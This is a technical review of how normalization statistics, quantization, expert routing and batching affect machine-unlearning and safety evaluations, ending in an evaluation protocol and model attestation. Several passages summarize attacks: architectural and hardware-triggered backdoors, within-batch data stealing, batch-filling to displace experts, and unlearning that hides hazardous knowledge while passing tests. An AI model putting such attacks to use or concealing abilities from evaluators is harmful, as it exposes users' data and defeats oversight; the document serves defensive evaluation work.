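Kalani and colleagues report that recalibration reverses forgetting, whereas Shen and Li write that nothing in their audit recovers removed content. Kalani's result concerns what survives in the weights. When Shen and Li say that the removed data don't explain the shifts, they mean data surviving in the statistics. Both findings can hold, because stale statistics that contain no trace of the removed data can still hide an ability that remains in the weights.

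The difference in size also has a plausible explanation. Badly wrong statistics usually damage accuracy on everything, as they did in *PURGE*'s early runs, so a checkpoint with them will tend to fail its benchmark, and Shen and Li's main counts include only checkpoints that passed. Researchers who train their own models and look for failures will see more extreme cases.

Shen and Li add that reversals as large as Kalani's appear in their data, but only in checkpoints that fail. Their largest gain, 58.6 points, was in accuracy on classes the model was supposed to *keep*, whereas Kalani and colleagues measured accuracy on removed data, which weakens the comparison. In the class-removal release, accuracy on the removed class stayed at zero even where recalibration improved accuracy on the other classes. The audit therefore includes large improvements in damaged models, but no 78-point recovery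 of accuracy on removed data.

The moderate shifts in MU-Bench also look mostly like repairs. For bad teaching on CIFAR-100, recalibration raised average accuracy by 2.5 points on the removed data, 2.2 on the retained data and 1.9 on test data. A model that still contained information about the removed images might gain more accuracy on them than on test images, but the difference here is only 0.6 points. Shen and Li could not confidently establish even the 2.5-point gain, because it averages only three variants of the method. Their membership attack on this release also became no more successful after recalibration.

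How each team recalibrates could also affect the results. About half of the effect Shen and Li first measured came from an error in their procedure, and correcting it reduced the largest average shift from 5.0 points to 2.5.

The audit is the better guide for someone choosing among published checkpoints that pass their benchmark. It suggests that the statistics rarely determine the result. Kalani's finding matters more to someone developing a new method, who doesn't yet know whether it passes a benchmark and could mistake the effects of broken statistics for successful forgetting.

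### Forgetting in the output and forgetting inside the network

Accuracy on a removed class can stay at zero after recalibration even if the network still recognizes the class. Suppose a photo of a cat produces a score of 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and an unlearning method lowers the final layer's "cat" score by 5 for every image. The "cat" score is now 1, so the model classifies the photo as a dog. Recalibration can correct the signals that reach the final layer, but it doesn't change the 5-point reduction.

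Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) show in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that this kind of change is enough to pass the usual tests. When a network's features for each class cluster tightly around a single point, as often happens late in training, changing only the final layer can reduce accuracy on the removed data to almost nothing while preserving accuracy on the retained data. They confirm this in experiments and conclude that many leading methods seem to work mainly because the final layer no longer matches the features it receives. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, also locate a problem in the final layer when a method removes whole classes.

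Other researchers have looked for the removed class directly in the features. In *Can Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that unlearning can suppress a model's predictions while leaving the arrangement of its features largely unchanged, so a linear probe can still recover the forgotten label. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), the original model for a ten-class task recognized 89% to 98% of test images, depending on the class. After unlearning, linear probes still identified 69% to 95% of images from the forgotten class, depending on the method and the class.

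These figures should be compared with a control, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of the class the model was supposed to forget. In an MNIST (handwritten digit) experiment in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), a model retrained without the removed data reached 95.3% accuracy on that data once its final layer had been refitted. That model had never learned the removed data, so filters that detect strokes and curves in some digits evidently work well enough on others. Probe accuracy is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge only if it is clearly higher on the unlearned model than on a retrained one.

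Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by not using the forgotten data. They fitted a single linear map on separate calibration images and tested it on 14 unlearning methods, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Within seconds, the map restored accuracy on the forgotten data to within a few percent of the original model's. Recalibration is a more limited intervention of the same type, since it can shift and rescale each channel but can't mix features as a general linear map can. This may be why Jung and colleagues could reverse so many methods, while recalibration left the classes Shen and Li removed at zero accuracy.

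*Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* uses retrained models as the standard and finds that many class-unlearning methods pass the usual tests but leave subtle traces of the deleted class. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) criticizes the usual tests more generally for relying on output measures such as accuracy in small-scale experiments.

The same gap between output and knowledge exists in language models, which have no running statistics that could cause it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives some of the numbers. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to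 the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Two of the methods had shifted the models' internal signals in one direction whenever the text was about cybersecurity. Removing that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is close to what correcting the mean does in a batch-normalized network, although here the researchers had to find the shift themselves.

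## Do models without running statistics have a similar weakness?

Most language models use layer or RMS normalization, which stores no running statistics and doesn't mix inputs, so the results for image classifiers don't apply to them. But other parts of a deployed model can depend on calibration data or on the other inputs in the batch. These include quantization scales, some ways of routing inputs inside the model, and the order in which a chip adds numbers.

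### Layer and RMS normalization

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token inside the network as a list of d numbers. Layer normalization rescales this list using its own mean and variance:

y_j = γ_j(x_j − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β_j

where μ = (1/d) Σ_k x_k and σ² = (1/d) Σ_k (x_k − μ)²

RMS normalization leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square:

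y_j = γ_j x_j / √((1/d) Σ_k x_k² + ε)

For a token represented by two numbers, 1 and 7, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0, the mean is 4 and the variance is 9, so layer normalization gives −1 and 1. The root mean square is 5, so RMS normalization gives 0.2 and 1.4. Neither calculation uses another user's text. Tokens in the same prompt affect one another elsewhere in the network, but they all belong to one request.

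As in batch normalization, the scale γ is a trained weight rather than a statistic, so any edit to it would change a hash of the weights. The model computes μ and σ², or the root mean square, afresh for every token and doesn't store them, so there is nothing to recalibrate. Shen and Li therefore say that their audit of unlearned image classifiers implies nothing about language models.

### Quantization scales

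Quantization represents numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so the software divides the range of the original numbers into 255 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest of those values. The size of a step is called the scale. A wider range makes the steps larger and increases the rounding error.

There are two ways to choose the scale for activations, the signals inside the network. In static quantization, an engineer passes calibration data through the model once, records the range at each point and stores a fixed scale. In dynamic quantization, the software measures the range while the model is running. A static scale resembles a running statistic because both are computed from data without a gradient step. A dynamic scale resembles a batch statistic if one range covers the whole batch.

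Suppose one user's values lie between −1 and 1, and two of them are 0.32 and 0.38. The table shows what happens to these two values when another user's input in the same batch contains a value of 50.

| Batch | Range | Step | 0.32 becomes | 0.38 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user alone | −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.322 | 0.376 |
| With the second user | −1 to 50 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second user's input has erased the difference between the first user's values. A larger batch wouldn't reduce this effect, because a single extreme value sets the range. An input that stays within the existing range has no effect, whereas every input shifts a batch mean at least slightly. Giving each input its own range would prevent one user's input from affecting another's.

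Küchler, Petrov and colleagues found this link in published models (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, 2025). Of the 1,680 files they examined from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, 269 let information pass between the inputs in a batch. The cause was a dynamic quantization operation that takes the minimum and maximum over the whole batch. The leak seems unintentional, and Küchler and colleagues say it may be hard to exploit.

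### How a checker can prove that inputs stay separate

Küchler and colleagues built their checker because someone who can alter a model's structure could deliberately make one user's request affect or expose another's. The checker tries to prove that a model has batch isolation by following every possible path of influence through the model's computation graph, the list of operations that turns inputs into outputs. It doesn't search for known attacks or compare sample outputs.

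Each user in the batch gets a number as a label, and each value in the graph carries a record of which users might have influenced it. A complete record could become very long, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest labels. If these are equal, at most one user has influenced the value, and if they differ, at least two have. Weights and other constants start with a neutral label that changes nothing when combined with another.

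When an operation combines several values, the result takes the lowest and highest labels found among them. The table shows examples for a batch of three users.

| Operation | Labels of the inputs | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply user 2's value by a weight | (2, 2) and neutral | (2, 2) |
| Average several of user 2's values | All (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Find the maximum over the batch | (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) | (1, 3) |
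| Divide user 2's value by that maximum | (2, 2) and (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

Combining labels can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so a label that mixes users can never go back to being a single user's label. Two numbers are therefore enough for a proof. At the end, the checker compares the labels on each user's output with the expected label. This also catches an operation that moves data to the wrong place. If user 3's data ended up in user 2's output, that output would carry the label (3, 3) instead of (2, 2).

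Under the same rules, layer normalization passes because it averages only values with the same label. Batch normalization passes in evaluation mode, where the stored mean is a constant with a neutral label, but fails in training mode, where the mean combines values with different labels.

The checker records that one value might influence another even if the influence turns out to be zero, so a file that fails could still be harmless. A pass is a proof, but only for the input dimensions that were tested, so an operator who serves several batch sizes or text lengths has to check each version. The method also needs a graph whose dimensions don't depend on the data, and a labelling rule for every operation in it.

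These requirements limit what we can conclude from the survey of Hugging Face. The checker proved 361 of the 1,680 files free of leaks, flagged 269, and reached no verdict on the other 1,050. Among the files with a verdict, 43% leaked, but the rate could be very different among the rest. Speed is less of a problem, since even the most complex models took under 30 minutes to check on an ordinary 32-processor server.

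### Why static scales hardly moved unlearned models

Shen and Li tested whether static quantization scales could affect the measured success of unlearning, as running statistics sometimes do. They used 118 published checkpoints, 71 of convolutional networks and 47 of transformers. Most language models are transformers, but these were trained to classify images. They use layer normalization.

The scale at each of 52 points in a convolutional network and 149 in a transformer depended on the largest absolute value that any of 512 calibration images produced. Shen and Li changed the images in the calibration set and repeated the test thirteen times per checkpoint. No checkpoint's accuracy on removed, retained or test data moved by more than their threshold of 1.2 percentage points. The largest average change on removed data was 0.29 points for a convolutional network and 0.17 for a transformer.

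This is a fairly strong null result. One comparison used two calibration sets that differed only in whether a few images came from the removed data or from a matched set of retained data. It found no consistent effect in any real checkpoint. When Shen and Li added artificial shifts to their measurements, the same comparison detected a 1-point shift in at least 90% of the convolutional networks and a half-point shift in at least 90% of the transformers.

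Part of the reason is that a maximum depends on one image, so replacing a few ordinary images usually doesn't change it. Only about 12% of the scales changed. Even when Shen and Li calibrated entirely on removed images, only three of the 71 convolutional networks passed the threshold, though one of them changed by 6.1 points. None of the transformers passed it, and their largest change was 0.27 points.

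These results are compatible with the leaks in the Hugging Face files because the two studies examined different kinds of scale. A static scale is fixed before any user arrives, so it can't carry information from one user to another, and the checker would treat it as a constant. The leaking files recomputed their scales for every batch. The checker tests whether any influence is possible, however small, while Shen and Li measured how far ordinary images change average accuracy. Neither study shows what a deliberately extreme calibration image could do. Such an image could set a scale on its own, and the resulting rounding error would affect every later user.

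### Rounding the weights can change refusals

Quantization can also change a model's behaviour without further training. Many people run language models whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits, and this rounding can affect whether the model refuses harmful requests. Because it changes the weights, it affects every user equally and creates no link between them.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Llama's result was a drop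 in compliance, but quantizing Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of replies that continued into harmful content from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an automated judge, and by more according to human labels. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then found that these effects depended on the specific pattern of the rounding errors, not just their size. Shuffling the errors or replacing them with random noise of the same size moved the models by several points in some runs, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the change, and halving them still made Llama comply 5.8 points less often.

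Ordinary quality tests can miss such changes. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantization format. In nine of them, quality scores held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use calibration data to decide how to round the weights.

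The evidence on particular methods is inconsistent. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by 23 points with AWQ in Kadadekar's study, but Kaya found that AWQ did not reproduce the shift in Llama's behaviour seen with simple rounding. The studies used different prompts and probably different AWQ software. They agree better on Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, which changed judged refusal by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models and shifted neither of the two models Kaya tested with it.

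*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also says that earlier findings on quantization after training were inconclusive and that most studies tested only static methods. The effect on safety of dynamic quantization, the kind that can link users, has therefore been studied less than that of static quantization.

### Expert routing that depends on the batch

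Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two routing methods. In token-choice routing, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, so other tokens don't affect where it goes. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes a limited number of tokens, and a token can lose its place to one with a higher score. If those tokens come from different users, one user's text can change how the model processes another's. Küchler and colleagues cite two 2024 papers showing that this can leak user data, though inefficiently.

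Token-choice models can acquire a similar dependence when an operator tries to make them faster. Each expert that any token needs has to be loaded from memory, and the number grows quickly with the batch. If each token uses k of N experts at random, a batch of B tokens needs on average

N(1 − (1 − k/N)^B)

experts. With N = 128 and k = 8, a single token needs 8 experts and a batch of 16 tokens needs about 82.

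*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of experts a model loads for each batch. The model keeps the few highest-ranked experts for each token, then fills the token's remaining places only with experts it is already loading for other tokens in the batch. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% in one model and 15% in a larger one, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

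Their tests also show how much a token can come to depend on the tokens alongside it. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy when each token kept only its first three choices, with and without borrowing.

| Test | Three experts only | Three plus borrowed experts | Usual eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 51.2% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 45.7% | 58.6% | 60.2% |
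| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.4% | 61.2% | 62.1% |

A token that the model processes alone can use only its three guaranteed experts, because there are no other tokens whose experts it could share. With this setting, the model would be much more likely to answer the same programming question incorrectly on a quiet server than on a busy one. Guaranteeing each token more of its own chosen experts reduces the risk. With five guaranteed experts, accuracy on the programming test was 63.2% even without sharing.

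*XShare*, by Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026), goes further and chooses one set of experts for the whole batch. It adds up all the tokens' scores for each expert and keeps the experts with the highest totals, along with each token's top-scoring expert. Each token can then use only experts from this set, so its second-highest-scoring expert may be unavailable if other tokens gave that expert low scores. The method activated up to 30% fewer experts and kept accuracy within 1% of the original.

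An attacker could in principle fill a batch with tokens that favour particular experts, displacing the experts that another user's tokens need. The methods in both papers guarantee each token at least its first-choice expert, which limits the damage, but the papers focus on speed and accuracy. Comparing refusal rates when a request is batched with ordinary inputs and with hostile ones would show whether the remaining influence matters for safety.

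### Batch size, hardware and the order of addition

Even a model with no shared scales or experts can respond differently in a different batch. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. In fast software, the order depends partly on the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different text alone and in a batch, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score.

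Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran 500 questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one at a time and then in batches of 50. On average, the largest change in any token's score on a question was 0.28, and the model's first token changed on five questions. They prove that the top token can't change if its lead over the next one is more than twice the largest change in score. The median lead was 2.31, so most answers were safe from such a change. When they compared the usual 16-bit number formats with a more precise one, every token that changed had a lead below 0.25.

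A changed token can still alter everything after it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt that produced the same text when run alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. In a batch of eight copies, the text diverged at token 58. Because this example covers only one prompt, it doesn't show how often this happens.

For refusals, the effect appears to be small. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) used automated scoring on three small models and found that changing the batch conditions flipped 0.51% of safety labels. A manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over the full set. Across 15 models, automated scoring gave rates from 0% to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81.

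Kadadekar also varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect. The test could only detect differences of about 4.7 points or more, and only 22.1% of the requests were confirmed to have run together, so it doesn't rule out a small effect. Of the 31 answers whose safety changed, 28 became less safe.

A further experiment traced at least some of the changes to the batch's effect on the calculation. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had previously changed and ran them again in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. 22 labels changed with the normal settings, and none changed with a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch. An attacker has much less control here than over batch statistics, because the other inputs in a batch affect the order of addition mainly through the size of the batch rather than their content.

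Putting several items into a single prompt, for example to grade 25 short answers at once, has a different effect. The model reads all the items, so they can influence one another regardless of the software. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that regrouping the items changed 6% to 15% of decisions in four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. That is far more than the rounding effect on refusals, although the tasks differ.

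Hardware can also affect a model's output, because two types of graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who can alter a model beforehand can use this to make identical weights give different answers to a chosen input on different chips. The attack worked on image classifiers, including a transformer, with success rates above 90% for most pairs of chips. Comparing checkpoint hashes can't reveal the difference, because the weights are the same on both machines. In a model that nobody has tampered with, these variations rarely change the predicted class.

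## How should a safety evaluation control for normalization statistics?

A safety evaluation should treat the running statistics as part of the model. The evaluator should record them separately from the weights, check whether inputs affect one another, repeat the safety tests after recalibration, and test the exact version that will be deployed. Experiments support only parts of this protocol, and the rest follows from how the layers work.

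| Step | What it detects | What it misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hash the weights and statistics separately, and record each layer's mode | New statistics behind unchanged weights | Anything harmful already present at the first hash | Tested on unlearned models |
| 2. Run the same input alone, in several batch sizes and with different companions | Inputs that affect one another | How much damage a specially designed companion could do | The effect is well tested, but this procedure is inferred |
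| 3. Recalibrate on named data and repeat the safety tests | Results that depend on the saved statistics | Triggers nobody has tried, and abilities hidden by the final layer | Tested for unlearning, inferred for backdoors |
| 4. Test the version for deployment, repeat after every change, and log drift | Statistics that have changed or gone stale | Changes that come and go between two checks | Tested for fine-tuning, inferred for models that adapt in use |

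### Record the weights and the statistics separately

A checkpoint stores each array under a name, so a short script can separate the weights and affine parameters from everything else the model stores, such as running means, running variances and quantization scales, and hash each group. If only the second group's hash changes, someone has recalibrated the model, edited its statistics or run it in training mode.

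Shen and Li built this check into their recalibration code. The code stops if the hash of the trained parameters has changed or the hash of the statistics has not. In all 90 pairs of models with identical weights but different statistics, the parameter hashes matched, so hashing only the weights would not have detected any of the differences.

The evaluator should also record the mode of every normalization layer during training and in use, since a script can freeze a layer's weights and still leave it in training mode. Shen and Li sorted unlearning methods by whether each method's code updated the statistics on batches containing removed data, before comparing results. Recalibration later changed accuracy by an average of 1.90 points for the four methods that made these updates and 0.03 points for the two that never did. The comparison is rough because it mixes two accuracy measures and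 some of the published code didn't run, so Shen and Li had to infer its behaviour.

A hash cannot show where the statistics came from. Both public releases in Shen and Li's audit saved the statistics, but neither recorded which images, image processing or averaging rule produced them. Only the people who made a checkpoint can supply that information.

The evaluator should reproduce a known result before changing anything. Shen and Li measured 83.28% accuracy for one original model, which matched the published figure exactly. When they prepared the images in two slightly different ways, accuracy fell to 82.17% and 81.31%. An unnoticed set-up error could therefore change accuracy by as much as the effect the evaluator is looking for.

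### Check whether inputs affect one another

The evaluator runs one input alone, then in batches of several sizes. Next, the evaluator keeps the batch size fixed and changes the other images in the batch, from a mixed set to images of a single class and then to images with extreme values. Finally, the evaluator runs the input alone again. The comparison should use the model's output scores, because the scores can change without changing the label.

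If the scores change with the other inputs in the batch while the batch size stays fixed, the inputs are probably affecting one another through batch statistics, a shared quantization range or expert routing. If the scores change only with the batch size, rounding is more likely the cause. Shen and Li found one image whose classification changed because the software switched calculation routines when the batch size changed. If the last solo run differs from the first, the model itself has probably changed, and a new hash of the statistics will show whether they changed too.

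The tolerance for rounding error has to be small enough for the test to detect a weak effect of one image on the others in its batch. In a batch of 200, one image may shift the others' normalized values by only about 0.005. Rounding a number just above 1 to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to 0.004, which could hide the effect. In 32-bit precision, the rounding error is below 0.0000001. The evaluator should therefore run the test in 32-bit precision where possible, and repeat it in the format the service will use.

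The checker that Küchler and colleagues built can prove that inputs stay separate for fixed input dimensions, which no number of trial runs can do. However, it assumes that the server forms batches correctly and that nothing leaks when the server passes saved state between requests. Trial runs on the real service are still useful because they test those assumptions too.

### How to recalibrate exactly

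Shen and Li's recalibration procedure, which they call a refit, keeps every trained parameter fixed and works as follows:

1. Draw 8,000 images at random from the training data that the model was allowed to keep.
2. Process them as the original training script did, including random crops and flips.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each channel in the first normalization layer over the whole sample, and store them.
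4. Move to the next normalization layer, whose inputs have now passed through the finished layers before it, and continue in order to the last.
5. Measure accuracy on other images, processed in the way the release uses for testing.

Fitting the layers in order solves the problem that Wu and Johnson found with small batches, because the earlier layers already use their final statistics. Changing the image order and batch size changed the accuracy by 0.0 points.

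Exact variances also need the right averaging rule. For batches of equal size, Wu and Johnson combine the batch means μ_b and variances σ_b² like this:

μ = average(μ_b) and σ² = average(σ_b² + μ_b²) − μ²

Suppose two batches have means of −1 and 1, and each has a variance of 1. The formula gives a combined variance of 2. Averaging the two variances gives 1, because it ignores the distance between the means.

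The image processing matters even more. Shen and Li first recalibrated on images prepared for testing, which have a fixed central crop instead of random ones. They noticed the mistake because a model from which nothing had been removed lost 2.55 points of test accuracy, compared with 0.08 when they used the training crops. The release's configuration file described different processing from its training script, so an evaluator who trusted the file would have made a similar mistake.

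Sample size mattered much less. Using 4,000 or 16,000 images instead of 8,000 typically changed a checkpoint's result by 0.10 to 0.15 points.

### Ten samples and a margin fixed in advance

A single recalibration might give an unusual result because of the images it happened to use. Shen and Li therefore required all ten recalibrations of a checkpoint, each with new images and new random crops, to raise its accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

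Suppose a checkpoint's typical (median) shift is exactly 1.2 points. Each new sample is then equally likely to give a result above or below the margin, like a coin toss. The probability that all ten land above it is

p = (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001

If the typical shift is smaller than 1.2 points, ten results above the margin are even less likely. The calculation doesn't assume that the shifts are normally distributed, but it does require the evaluator to fix the margin before seeing the results. Ten shifts ranging from 1.3 to 1.7 points all exceed a margin of 1.2, but some fall below 1.5, so an evaluator who set the margin afterwards could get either conclusion.

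The number of samples needed also depends on how many checkpoints the evaluator tests. If all 221 checkpoints in the audit had sat exactly at the margin, on average about 0.2 checkpoints would have passed by chance, far fewer than the 47 that did. With eight samples instead of ten, the lowest possible p-value would have been 0.0039, too high for the correction Shen and Li used for testing many checkpoints at once. A stricter correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would have needed 13 samples.

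The rule misses some real shifts. If each sample has a 90% chance of landing above the margin, all ten do so only 35% of the time. When Shen and Li added artificial shifts to the results for 150 checkpoints, the test detected a 2-point shift in all of them and a 1.5-point shift in 134. The test also counts only increases. A safety evaluator concerned about changes in either direction needs a two-sided version, which doubles p to about 0.002.

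The ten samples all use the same weights, so they show that the shift is a stable property of one checkpoint, but not that the same training method would produce it again from another random seed.

The evaluator also has to measure the allowance for ordinary recalibration effects separately for each set of models. Shen and Li found shifts of up to 0.698 points in models that had never undergone unlearning, and raised the allowance to 0.736 points after looking at the spread among ten retrained models. For a set of networks they trained themselves, the allowance was only 0.085 points.

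This control requires a modest amount of compute. Recalibrating and scoring 15 checkpoints once took 3,368 seconds on part of an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. This is about 225 seconds per checkpoint, so all ten repetitions would take about 37 minutes per checkpoint. Slower safety tests would add more time because the evaluator has to rerun them in every repetition.

### A checkpoint that passes and then fails

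One MU-Bench checkpoint had gone through "bad teaching" to remove 2% of its training data. MU-Bench's limit for the gap between accuracy on removed data and on test data is 0.05. The checkpoint passed with a gap of 0.0414 when it used its saved statistics, but recalibrating them raised the gap to 0.0573, so it failed even though no weight had changed.

The new gap is 5.73 percentage points, which is 0.73 over the limit of 5. Subtracting the 0.736-point allowance for ordinary recalibration leaves 4.99 points, which passes, but subtracting the smaller allowance of 0.698 points leaves 5.03, which fails. The evidence can't support a firm verdict on this checkpoint, so an evaluator should report it as borderline.

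Neither reading is the single correct one. The saved statistics are part of what a user downloads, so the gap of 0.0414 describes how the model will behave if nobody changes it. But those statistics may no longer match the weights, in which case the gap partly reflects how the unlearning software handled the statistics. Recalibration removes that influence and treats every model the same way, but its result still depends somewhat on which images and image processing are chosen.

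Recalibration isn't simply a stricter test either. Another MU-Bench checkpoint went from 0.0503 to 0.0437, and so from failing to passing.

Shen and Li recommend publishing the result with the saved statistics and adding one line on which data was used for recalibration and how much recalibration changed the result. They advise against overwriting the saved statistics. This seems right, because someone about to deploy the checkpoint unchanged needs the result with the saved statistics, while someone who wants to know what the weights can still do also needs the recalibrated result.

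The evaluator should report ordinary accuracy next to both, because a broken model can pass MU-Bench's rule. Shen and Li applied the rule to 40 networks they had trained on photos of house numbers. All 40 passed, including 19 that were much less accurate than a retrained model. In some of them, training had failed so badly that millions of weights were no longer finite numbers.

### Repeating the safety tests, triggers included

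The evaluator should repeat every test that matters, because recalibration can affect different measures differently. MU-Bench also publishes a score that compares a model's answers on the removed data with those of an untrained network. Recalibration moved this score beyond its margin in all 18 bad-teaching checkpoints, but moved accuracy on the removed data beyond its own margin in 12. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Shen and Li recalibrated only three times for the published score.

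To test for a backdoor, the evaluator can recalibrate the normalization statistics on ordinary training images, on images like those the model will process in use, and on a deliberately one-sided set. The test can use the same kind of backdoor-free control model as a test of a repaired classifier. After each recalibration, the evaluator measures ordinary accuracy and the attack success rate for every known trigger. The evaluator should also repeat the search for unknown triggers each time, because a trigger that has no effect under the saved statistics may work under new ones.

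This part of the protocol is inferred from the formula and from the repairs that changed only the statistics. It would catch a backdoor that routine recalibration activates, but to catch one that needs statistics no ordinary dataset produces, the evaluator would also have to optimize the statistics directly to make the model misbehave.

### Why a cheaper check will not do

Shen and Li looked for something in the checkpoint files that would predict which models recalibration would move. They tried three measures, and none worked across all methods:

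- The distance between a checkpoint's statistics and the original model's distinguished some methods from others, but did not reliably identify the affected checkpoints within a method.
- The number of batches that each layer had counted was nearly the same everywhere.
- The distance that the weights had moved from the original model was a useful predictor in four of nine groups of checkpoints, all trained on CIFAR-10. It predicted nothing reliably in the three CIFAR-100 groups.

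An evaluator with many similar CIFAR-10 models could use the last measure to decide which to test first.

### Test the deployed version, and keep testing

The evaluator should run the final tests on the exact files, number format and layer modes that will be deployed. If deployment software merges each normalization layer into the preceding layer's weights, the separate statistics disappear and the old hashes no longer apply. The evaluator then has to test and hash the merged model.

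A model needs new tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the statistics' hash stays the same, because frozen statistics can stop matching the network's activations as its weights change. When Shen and Li fine-tuned networks on retained data alone, freezing the statistics lowered test accuracy by 9.5 points.

A log of drift shows how large a change was, which a hash can't do. For each channel, the evaluator can record

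drift = |μ_new − μ_old| / σ_old

along with the ratio of the new variance to the old one. To look for stale statistics, μ_old is the saved mean and μ_new the mean after recalibration. Shen and Li used a similar measure on 20 checkpoints, the ten that recalibration had moved most and the ten it had moved least. The median distance was 0.0081 standard deviations in the first ten and 0.0029 in the others. Choosing the extremes makes the difference look clearer than it would in a typical collection.

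The log should include the largest values for each layer as well as the median. In Biswas's pruned intrusion detectors, a few channels caused most of the damage while the median error was close to zero.

A model that adapts during use has no single final version, so the evaluator has to test a series of saved copies. A few dozen batches can replace most of a running mean, so on a busy service, hostile inputs could distort the statistics and ordinary inputs could restore them between two daily checks. Logging drift after every update would reveal this, and the operator could go back to the last tested copy whenever drift exceeds a limit. No experiment seems to have established what that limit should be.

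### What unlearning papers report

Batch normalization complicates unlearning. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (2022) warned that "care must be taken" with models that use it and called for more work on the problem.

Most later papers don't mention the statistics. Shen and Li searched the text of 19 relevant papers and found mentions in four. To choose the 19, they collected 52 papers, kept the 42 that used the word "unlearn" at least 15 times, and picked from those. They searched for terms such as "BatchNorm" and "running mean", after removing spaces and hyphens so that they wouldn't miss terms split across lines. *PURGE* had 13 matches and the other three had two or three each.

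Shen and Li sampled papers they already had, many from three large conferences, so the share may differ in the wider field. The search also covered only papers, not code, and *PURGE*'s public code includes a recalibration test that isn't in the first version of its paper.

### Proving which model is in use

A careful evaluation is of little use to outsiders if the operator can deploy a different model afterwards. Several proposals would let outsiders check that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated, but they can rely on such a check for a batch-normalized model only if it covers the running statistics.

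In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The hardware signs a record of the program it has loaded. Their system publishes hashes of the model, the test code and the test data alongside the result. When the model later serves users, the protected program compares the model's hash with the published one and stops if they differ. Each user session starts in a fresh environment, so changes to the statistics could not carry over between sessions.

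The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a small language model on it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use. They also allow an operator to test a compressed copy of a model and deploy the full version, with proof that the copy came from it. A safety evaluator shouldn't accept tests of the copy alone, because rounding a model's weights can change which requests it refuses.

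Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid running the whole model in protected hardware. Their system, AFTUNE, divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. The company doing the fine-tuning commits to hashes of the numbers at the edges of every block. Later, the customer picks some blocks, and protected hardware recomputes them. If k blocks are wrong and the customer checks a share π of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one is about

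1 − (1 − π)^k

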